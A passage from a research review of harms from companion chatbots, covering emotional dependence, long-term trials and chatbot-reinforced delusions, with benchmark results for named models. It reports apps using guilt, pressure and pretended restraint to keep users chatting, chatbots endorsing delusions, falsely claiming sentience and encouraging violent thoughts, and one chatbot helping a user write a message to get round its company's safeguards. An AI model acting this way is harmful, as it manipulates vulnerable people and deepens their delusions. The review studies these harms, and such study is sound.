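The "dependence" in the paper's title means trust and a stated intention to return. Cheng and colleagues did not measure distress at separation, and one conversation could hardly have displaced anyone's friends. Some of the gap between the approving and disapproving versions of the chatbot may also come from people's dislike of being scolded, since the researchers told the disapproving version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the 2025 preprint. The team looked for a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

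Even so, the results suggest one way that users could lose contact with other people. Someone who feels more in the right after each argument, and less inclined to apologise, may end up with fewer people to talk to and a chatbot they trust a little more. The experiments were too short to show whether this happens.

A chatbot's memory probably deepens the user's bond with it, because a new companion would have to learn everything about the user again. Most of the evidence is about how users react to loss. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' Reddit posts showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health, especially among those who had described the chatbot as a partner. De Freitas proposes experiments that would vary personalisation and repeated contact directly.

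A chatbot's claims to have feelings work differently, because they give the user somebody to look after. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a post by a Replika user who knew the chatbot was a program but still feared that, if they could no longer talk to it, it might "curl up in a ball in the corner of her virtual space forever". Knox and colleagues call this problem the absence of a natural endpoint. Human friendships lapse when people move house or change jobs, without either person having to end them. Users have to decide to stop talking to a companion chatbot, and may feel that stopping is cruel.

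Some companion apps make it harder for users to end a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and say goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, pressure, teasing or pretended physical restraint to keep the user there. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is marketed as a wellness aid, never used these tactics. They are evidently avoidable, though the audit can't show whether the other companies wanted such replies or simply failed to stop their characters from speaking melodramatically.

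The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a research chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six prepared answers. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. A message describing Jessie grabbing the user's arm kept them for 63 seconds, and a plea that she existed only for them kept them for 42.

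People stayed mainly because they were curious or angry, not because they enjoyed the conversation or felt guilty. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the user had repeated that they wanted to go. Many stayed polite about it, and one offered to come back that evening.

People who have talked to an unfamiliar chatbot for a minute and a half are far from dependent on it, and in a later experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app. Guilt may matter more after months, when the user has a relationship to feel guilty about. The apps are also most likely to get a chance to use these tactics on their keenest users. In the researchers' data from real conversations, people said goodbye in roughly one in ten to one in four conversations overall, but in more than half of the longest.

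### What happens over weeks and months

Fang and colleagues, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the best-known long experiment. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

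By the end, participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less, used it more compulsively and were more emotionally dependent on it, after allowing for their scores at the start. The link was strongest for dependence. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more because of it.

The randomized comparisons gave less expected results. For the same amount of use, people in the voice groups ended up slightly less dependent than those who typed, by 0.07 points on the five-point scale for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal topics such as advice and explanations were associated with more dependence. So a more human-sounding chatbot did not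 make people more dependent in this study, and practical use did not protect them. In the families' accounts, too, ChatGPT often began as a homework helper.

This trial has several limitations. It had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month might reflect the season. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk for hours. Dependence was also low from the start, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. People who had used companion apps before tended to finish with higher dependence scores, but most participants had never used one.

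A later set of trials varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. The researchers used steering vectors, patterns of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait in its replies. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate setting. At the highest setting, people liked the chatbot less and grew less attached to it, so an overly affectionate companion may put people off. But because engagement and attachment peaked at the same setting, a company that tunes its product for engagement could also maximize attachment without considering it.

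The change over time is more worrying. People liked the relationship-seeking chatbot at first, but its appeal faded with repeated use, while they warmed to a chatbot that avoided relationships. They also came to feel less understood by the relationship-seeking one, yet their distress at separation and their wish for more of its company grew. Because people were randomly assigned to a version, this is the best experimental evidence that a chatbot's behavior can cause something like dependence. A company that tested only first impressions would miss this change.

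Another study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), assigned some people to stop using AI for a time and compared them with a control group. Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered the questionnaires again, and those who had stopped were still less lonely (an adjusted difference of −0.164). The difference was only just statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. Those who had stopped were also still using ChatGPT less, which may explain the lasting benefit. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

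No randomised trial has lasted a year. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start were later more likely to use them for company and to confide in them. Users who stayed heavily engaged had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link.

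This could mean that dependence displaced human contact, or that isolation drove people to chatbots. The researchers measured time spent with other people only at the follow-up, so they can't say which came first. Almost two-thirds of the original sample had also dropped out. The indirect effect for an average user of a companion app was tiny, at about −0.02 in standardised terms, but a few people could still be doing very badly.

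### Evidence that companions help

Experiments also support the case for companions. De Freitas summarises a series, run by himself and others, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The relief came from feeling heard. Over a week of daily use, people felt less lonely after each session, but the relief did not build up. *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on how chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, cites two further studies that found the relief comparable to that from human contact.

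Chatbots do worse in other comparisons. In one experiment that De Freitas describes, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. He objects that the human pairs had briefly met in person first, and that the chatbot may have had no memory between sessions. Both objections are fair, though meeting in person is one of the things that people can offer and chatbots can't.

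The most encouraging result comes from a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion reported less loneliness, and felt more connected to their university, than those without one. If that holds up, a companion can help people reconnect with others. The companion's focus on well-being matters, since the audit of goodbyes found a similar contrast between Flourish and its competitors.

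In a study that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said that the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. The study had no comparison group, and some of these people might have got through the crisis anyway or turned to someone else. It also could not include anyone who died by suicide despite using the app. But bereaved families' accounts also infer what a chatbot did from the order of events, so if those accounts count as evidence, these users' reports do too. The same product could help some users and harm others, and De Freitas himself reports that audits have found companion apps responding badly to depression and thoughts of self-harm.

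These findings do not necessarily conflict with the trials, because relief after a conversation and loneliness after a month are different outcomes. A chatbot could provide the relief and still make someone lonelier over the month if it replaced time with friends. Fang and colleagues borrow the phrase "social snacking" for brief, light contact through technology that is fine as long as it does not replace more substantial social contact.

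Benefit and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues that sorted users of companion chatbots into types, including "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness and scored higher for problematic use. That shouldn't be surprising, because people who find relief in a chatbot have a reason to keep using it. A company therefore can't rule out dependence by showing that its users are satisfied.

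### An isolated adult who is happier with a companion

Suppose a widower in his sixties, whose children live abroad, talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening. He used to spend those hours watching television alone. He sleeps better now, says he is happier, and would be distraught to lose the chatbot.

The questionnaire that Fang and colleagues used would give him a high score for emotional dependence. But he may not be dependent in the fuller sense, since he has not tried to cut down and has no company in the evenings for the chatbot to displace. We can learn little about him from the trials. People who stop using AI may feel less lonely because they have friends to go back to, and he has none.

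Knox and colleagues say a companion harms its user if he is worse off overall than he would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. On the first comparison, the widower is not harmed if he would otherwise have watched television. But he might have done something else. Loneliness can push people to join a choir or ring an old colleague, and a companion that relieves the loneliness may also remove that motivation. Nobody can observe what he would have done, and when he says he is happier, he is comparing himself with his past self, not with how he would be now without the companion.

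The second comparison is more demanding. If another companion would have comforted him just as well and also encouraged him to accept a neighbour's invitation, then he is worse off than he could have been, and this definition counts him as harmed even though the chatbot made him happier. That seems too strong, because it would make almost any useful but imperfect product harmful. It is also hard to reconcile this definition, in a case like this one, with Knox and colleagues' statement that they don't count a failure to benefit as a harm.

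A narrower rule works better. The widower is harmed if the chatbot does something to keep him from a better life that he would otherwise have taken up. If the neighbour invites him to dinner and he stays home because he prefers the chatbot, that is his choice, though perhaps a sad one. But if he stays because the chatbot told him it would be lonely without him, the product has harmed him in a way that a better one would not have. The same is true if he comes to find people tiresome because they agree with him less readily than the chatbot does, though that would be much harder to detect.

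He also faces a risk that television never posed. The company can change the chatbot's character or shut it down, and he would lose the main relationship of his day without any say. This risk is not a harm until that happens, but it gives the company duties that the maker of an ordinary product wouldn't have, such as giving notice of changes and not making him more reliant than his comfort requires. A rule that took the companion away to protect him would cause the loss he fears, and might leave him with the television again.

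## Delusions that a chatbot reinforces

People can depend on a chatbot without believing anything false, but in other cases the conversation changes what someone believes, and that belief leads to harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate alleges that this led him to kill his mother, and Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege something similar about their own breakdowns. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published collections of such cases, analyses of real chat logs, mathematical models of how the beliefs grow, and tests of how chatbots respond to deluded users.

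### What counts as a delusion

Psychiatrists identify a delusion more by how a person holds a belief than by what the belief is. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from the DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual, which describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Common types are persecutory (people are plotting against me), grandiose (I have a special gift or mission) and erotomanic (someone is in love with me).

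An overvalued idea is milder than a delusion. The person holds an unreasonable belief and may organise their life around it, but can still admit that it might be wrong. For example, a man might think he has found a flaw in modern physics and spend every evening on it. If he would show his work to a physicist and listen to the answer, he has an overvalued idea. If he dismisses every objection as jealousy, he probably has a delusion. A chatbot's agreement may matter most to someone between these two states, because it could remove the doubt they still have.

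Researchers who have only text can't easily tell delusions from overvalued ideas. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) counted a message as delusional if its writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible, leaving out jokes and fiction. This criterion doesn't show whether the writer would have given up the belief if challenged. Counts of "delusional messages" therefore probably include overvalued ideas and some passing enthusiasms.

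In psychology, reinforcement means a consequence that makes a behaviour more likely to recur. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) gives the example of a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks a chatbot for reassurance about contamination. The reassurance brings relief, so the person asks again, and the compulsion continues. Delusion reinforcement is a similar process in which a chatbot's replies strengthen a fixed false belief by confirming it, elaborating on it or failing to question it. Most of the research measures only the replies, which can't show whether the person's belief grew stronger, because a chatbot can agree with a delusion that was already as firm as it could be.

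The press label "AI psychosis" is too broad, because psychosis involves hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and trouble functioning as well as delusions. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", because it names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a paper on how AI could alter what people believe, uses "AI-associated delusions" for cases that often lack the other symptoms of a psychotic disorder. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) doubt that the condition is new, since people with psychosis have long included the technology of their day in their delusions. They add, however, that books and films do not converse as chatbots do.

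### How a belief grows in conversation

Weilnhammer and colleagues describe how a chatbot can strengthen a user's suspicion that his neighbours are watching him. The chatbot validates the suspicion. The user feels understood, so he shares a more elaborate interpretation, and the chatbot validates that too. His conviction grows with each round. Any one of the replies might look kind if read on its own.

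Agreement is only part of how chatbots reinforce delusions. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that three features of chatbots combine: they mirror the user's language, generate personalized content, and validate claims without testing them against reality. The man with the physics theory might arrive with a hunch and leave with a name for it, several pages of equations and a draft letter to a journal. He would have thought of few of these details on his own, and each makes the theory look more like real physics. In this sense the user and the chatbot build the belief together. Augustin and colleagues offer the idea as a guide for research, and nobody has yet shown that the three features work this way in patients.

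Flatly contradicting a delusion often fails, as Mehta and colleagues point out. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) describes the non-collusive empathy that clinicians aim for. They take the person's fear seriously without agreeing with the belief behind it, and turn the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. A chatbot could tell the man who fears his neighbours that feeling watched must be exhausting, ask how he has been sleeping and suggest that he talk to his doctor, without agreeing that he is under surveillance. Such a reply is harder to produce than agreement or denial, and a rater who wanted to reward warmth could easily prefer one that colluded with the delusion.

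### Reports from users and their families

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, collected accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at King's College London, analyses 185 of them. Users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Two raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third settled disagreements.

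Of the 185 accounts, 102 (55%) were judged to clearly show delusions, and 50 of those 102 also described the chatbot validating the beliefs. Grandiose beliefs appeared in 58 of the 102 and persecutory ones in 35. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious (47), followed by religious ideas (18), mystical ideas about technology (17) and scientific or pseudoscientific discoveries (16). Across all 185 accounts, more than half mentioned social isolation, a third the breakdown of a relationship and a sixth the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide.

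The figure of 50 in 102 is hard to interpret. The form for relatives had no question about whether the chatbot had agreed with anything, so raters could count validation only where somebody mentioned it, and the true share may be higher. But everyone who filled in the form already blamed a chatbot, and the researchers could not check the accounts against chat logs. The form did include a question about whether the person had called the AI conscious, alive or real, which may partly explain why AI consciousness was the most common theme.

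Before the third rater stepped in, each pair of raters gave the same answer on delusions in 71% of accounts, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect). Readers can rarely tell from a short account written months later how firmly someone held a belief.

Relatives reported a loss of insight, where the person no longer recognised that something was wrong, 38 percentage points more often than users did. This could be because some users were still deluded when they wrote, though relatives may also have reported the most severe cases. Among the users who wrote for themselves, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis and 8% a psychotic disorder. Most of the dated cases began between April and September 2025, soon after OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The researchers note that more people were also using chatbots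 by then. They present the study as an early warning that cannot show how common such harms are or whether chatbots cause them.

### What the chat logs contain

Chat logs show what the chatbot actually replied, which accounts written afterwards cannot. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. The project's page at Stanford University (2026) gives 4,761 conversations, which averages about 82 messages each. The team excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so the collection can show what happens in conversations that involve delusion but not how common they are.

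There were too many messages to annotate by hand, so the researchers defined 28 features and had a language model from Google's Gemini family check every message for them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' own, about as well as the researchers' labels agreed with one another.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Conversations tended to run much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Moore and colleagues caution that such messages could keep people talking or could be more likely among people who already talk a great deal. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

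The individual cases show that the chatbots contributed ideas as well as agreeing with users. One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into conversation after conversation, revising it each time. The chatbot then told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Another participant came to believe that the AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, fell in love with the chatbot, and died by suicide while messaging it.

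Mehta and colleagues also used the logs of these 19 people, and a later test of chatbots used the logs of 18 of them. Many of the 19 came through the Human Line Project, which also collected the 185 reports. These studies therefore don't independently confirm one another where they agree. The logs come from a small group of people who had already concluded that a chatbot had harmed them. As far as anyone knows, most of them used GPT-4o.

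### Who influences whom

Mehta and colleagues used the logs of the 19 users to test whether the chatbots merely echoed people who were already deluded. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, and found that 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages did so. They then built a statistical model to predict the next label from the earlier ones.

The model has four pathways of influence: from the user to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the user, from the user's messages to the user's own later messages, and from the chatbot's replies to its own later replies. Every delusional message adds to a running total on each pathway that starts from its writer, and the total decays exponentially with each later turn. For a user's message, the prediction is

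log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + (strength × running total from the chatbot) + (strength × running total from the user)

and the formula for a chatbot's reply has the same form. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1.1 to them roughly triples the odds. Each pathway has its own strength, and its own half-life, the number of turns after which half of a message's influence has gone.

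| Pathway | Strength | Half-life (turns) |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot to its own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A delusional message from the user makes the chatbot's next reply much more likely to be delusional, but less than a quarter of that effect remains one reply later. The chatbot's influence on the user is weaker at first but fades more slowly, and after about two turns it is the stronger of the two. The chatbot's influence on itself lasts longest. Over whole conversations, it was on average the largest of the four influences (each party on itself and on the other), at 1.09, which is enough to raise a 10% chance of a delusional reply to about 25%. So the user usually introduces the delusion, and the chatbot's own earlier replies do much to keep it in the conversation.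 This fits how the software works, since it gives the model its own past replies to continue from.

Mehta and colleagues refitted their model without the pathway from chatbot to user. The reduced model predicted users' messages much worse, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). The chatbots' delusional replies therefore "Granger-cause" the users' delusional messages, meaning that the replies help to predict those messages beyond what the users' own past messages can.

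Granger causation is weaker than causation. A user who is becoming manic over a sleepless week might write stranger messages and get stranger replies, and the replies would then predict the next messages without causing them. The labels are also noisy, since about a third of the user messages that the labelling model flagged were not delusional according to most of the three human raters. The labelling model also read the three preceding messages as context, so a delusional reply may have made it more likely to flag the user's answer, which would exaggerate the influence that the study measures.

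Better evidence that a chatbot's replies influence its later ones comes from simulated conversations, where researchers can change one reply and observe the effect. In an experiment described by the University of Oxford, replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer. A language model also played the user, so the experiment does not show how a person's beliefs develop.

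### Why agreement can persuade a careful reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that even a good reasoner can come to trust a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything. They model the user as an ideal Bayesian, who starts with a probability for an idea and revises it by exactly the right amount as evidence arrives, given certain assumptions about where the evidence comes from. In their model, a sycophantic chatbot can lead this user into a delusional spiral.

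This illustration uses invented numbers and is much simpler than their model. The man with the physics theory gives it a 1% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 99. He thinks a chatbot is three times as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. By Bayes's rule, he should multiply his odds by three each time it agrees. One agreement raises his belief to about 3%, two to 8%, three to 21% and four to 45%. After five, the odds are 243 to 99, and he is about 71% sure that he has overturned modern physics.

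His arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot agrees with every theory, it is as likely to agree when the theory is false as when it is true. He should have multiplied his odds by one each time and stayed at 1%. He also treated the five agreements as independent, like the opinions of five physicists who had never met, but they came from one model in one conversation. A new chat would not help much if the product's memory had saved notes on his theory.

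A little suspicion at the start would have protected him. Suppose he had assumed a 10% chance that the chatbot agreed with everything, and that otherwise it would agree with 90% of true theories and 30% of false ones. After five agreements, he would be about 93% sure that the chatbot was a flatterer and would give his physics theory only about a 6% chance of being true.

Real chatbots make this suspicion harder to keep up because they do not agree with everything. If a chatbot corrects his spelling and finds a mistake in his algebra, he may assume it would also tell him if the theory were nonsense, and so believe he has earned its praise.

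### Tests of how chatbots answer deluded users

Deliberately exposing people to a chatbot that reinforces delusions, even in an experiment, would be unethical, as Mehta and colleagues note, so researchers test chatbots without real patients. Aquilina and colleagues created 30 fictional people based on 40 published cases. They had a language model play each one in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots, for a total of 4,200 conversations. Each fictional person had two versions, which became equally distressed and ended up talking about harming themselves or others, but only one version held a delusion.

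When the user was deluded, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The small models also directed users towards help less often when there was a delusion. In the last and most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B did so in 37% of turns without a delusion and 8% with one. Yet when asked, all the models rated the user's distress about equally whether or not the user was deluded, so they could detect the danger, but the delusion affected how they responded to it.

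Aquilina and colleagues traced this to the chatbot accepting the user's premise, and much less to its warmth. Long runs of replies that went along with the premise were associated with fewer offers of help when there was a delusion (a correlation of −0.44) and with slightly more when there was none (+0.26). Replies that validated the user's emotions were associated with fewer offers of help to about the same degree whether or not there was a delusion. The researchers hypothesize that each unchallenged premise makes it harder to object later. Their fictional users' beliefs involved only a sentient AI, an emotional bond with an AI, or a spiritual mission. None involved persecution, which appeared in about a third of the delusional cases in the King's College London study.

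*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead. Its 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, come from the logs of 18 users and were chosen because they clearly showed the behaviour being measured. At each user message, the model being tested gets the original text up to that point and writes a reply, which GPT-5.1 judges. For three of the 16 behaviours, the table gives the percentage of replies that showed each one.

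| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims to be sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 40.8 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 32.6 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
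| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7 | 48.9 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 57.1 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 |

Every model endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots did, but that comparison is too generous to the models. Most of the passages came from GPT-4o, and its rate of endorsement fell from 85% to 37% when the researchers ran it again. They had picked passages in which the first reply was bad, so a second attempt was likely to be better. The rerun also lacked the real product's system prompt and memory, either of which may have made the original replies worse. GPT-4o's 37% is the fairer baseline, and Grok 4.20 and three of the four Gemini models endorsed delusions more often than that.

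A model that rarely endorses delusions can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B endorsed few delusions but discouraged self-harm in only 6% of the replies where that was at issue, the worst result in the table. In a separate test, adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate of failure to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%.

Newer models do better on average, but not reliably. OpenAI's models got worse between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, then improved greatly by GPT-5.4. Google's Pro model improved from version 2.5 to 3.1, while its Flash-Lite model got worse. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 on any of the three measures. Extra reasoning before a reply made little difference. In one case, Qwen's written reasoning ruled out claiming to be sentient in a scientific sense but allowed the claim as part of the story. Treating a delusion as fiction lets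 a model get around a rule against endorsing delusions, and the user may not know that the model is telling a story.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar answer about newer models using simulated users in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, the version of their study in *Nature Medicine*. A language model played people with five kinds of psychological vulnerability, including psychosis, and tried to draw unsafe replies from nine chatbots over 810 conversations. Another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 scored highest. Newer versions generally scored lower than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning replies, and healthy controls drew fewer.

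Claude models played the users and did the scoring in this study, which might have favoured Claude. When the researchers used GPT-5 for both jobs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest. Twenty-seven clinicians also rated a sample of replies. The automatic scores correlated with a clinician's rating at 0.49, slightly higher than the correlation between two clinicians' ratings (0.41). So the automatic judge is about as good as a single clinician, but clinicians don't agree very closely on which replies are concerning. Scores rose as conversations went on, perhaps partly because each conversation stopped as soon as the simulated user got a clear failure, so the last exchange would often be the worst.

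The tests can give quite different figures for the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns in *Lost in Delusion* and endorsed them in 12% of replies in *DelusionEval*. In *Lost in Delusion* it wrote its own replies from the first message, whereas in *DelusionEval* it continued a delusional conversation that a user had been having with another chatbot. Moore and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a model might never have reached that point by itself. But this also happens in real use when a company replaces the model mid-conversation, or when users paste in text from an old chat, as the user with the ritual message did.

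Both kinds of test may also miss the early stage, when a person has an odd idea but has not yet declared a belief. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* summarises a benchmark by Yeung and colleagues in which chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that users expressed only indirectly. A good reply would probably help most at this early stage, while the person can still change their mind.

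Aquilina and colleagues tried to fix the four open models by changing their instructions. When a model assessed the user's distress before replying, it was less likely to assist with harm, but only if the user was not deluded. Models confirmed delusions less when they first judged whether the user was deluded and then wrote advice on how to respond. This method depends on the model's ability to recognise delusions, which was poor in some of the models that most needed help. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the deluded turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns in which the user was distressed but not deluded. Those users would often have received replies meant for someone with delusions.

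## How many people are affected, and whether the chatbot is the cause

Tests with simulated users can show which chatbots go along with a delusion, but not how many real people come to harm. A company can scan its users' messages to estimate how many show signs of a crisis. Estimating how many of them the chatbot made worse is harder, since some turned to it because they were already unwell, and some may have felt better afterwards. Estimating how many would have stayed well if they had never used a chatbot is harder still. Most published figures cover only signs of crisis.

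### What OpenAI counted

The figures journalists and researchers cite most come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, a post dated 27 October 2025. The newsletter Platformer converted the post's percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
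|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

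OpenAI defined each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations. It explains that a system sensitive enough to be useful will also raise false alarms, which can outnumber real cases when the condition is rare. Suppose that 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users. It would flag 0.07% of users, the same as OpenAI's figure, and about five in seven of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI's post did not give the system's error rate or say whether the company had corrected for false alarms. The system could also have missed many people, including anyone who hid their state of mind from ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

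The company did not try to estimate whether ChatGPT had contributed to any of these crises. It noted that people everywhere experience emotional distress, so any product with this many users will have some in crisis.

In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied OpenAI's suicide figure to 900 million weekly users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI released its first report on teenage users in October 2026, but the figures in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) cover time spent, not crises. The average of under 15 minutes a day is little guide to the fewer than 2% of teenagers who used ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager took one or left within five minutes.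 Some of them would have stopped anyway, so measuring the reminder's effect requires a comparison with teenagers who saw none.

### Patients, case reports and a reader survey

Psychiatric records cover people whom a clinician has examined. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, then read those notes by hand. In 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis.

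Bergson and colleagues say this figure agrees with OpenAI's 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The agreement means little, because their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of ordinary users and of messages in a single week. The Vanderbilt figure is also probably too low, because a patient could be counted only if somebody at the clinic heard about the chatbot and wrote it down.

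A Danish team did a similar search of psychiatric records in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. This count also depends on what staff happened to record.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of chatbot-related cases after reading the news, but it never came. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he says that cases in which a chatbot triggers psychosis in a person with no history of it are "very rare". His experience counts against the more alarming press coverage, but part of his evidence is that people do not come to hospital saying that AI caused their illness. Few patients in the middle of a delusion would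 say that, and some, such as a man who thinks he has overturned modern physics, may see no reason to go to hospital.

Doctors have also published reports on single patients. These are much more detailed, but they can't show how common such cases are, because doctors tend to write up striking ones.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about cases among people they knew, which can include people who never see a doctor. According to a commenter on the blog, the survey found six cases that Alexander classed as "totally psychotic" and 16 as "crackpot". With numbers this small, the six could by chance have been three or ten. The reports are also second-hand, and the blog's readers are not typical of the public. Another commenter objected that the survey should have asked how many of each reader's friends used chatbots, and would have answered none. Including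 people who don't use chatbots makes any estimate of the risk to users too low.

### What a count of deaths cannot show

Suppose that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate, about 9 per 100,000 people a year. Among 800 million users, that comes to

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year,

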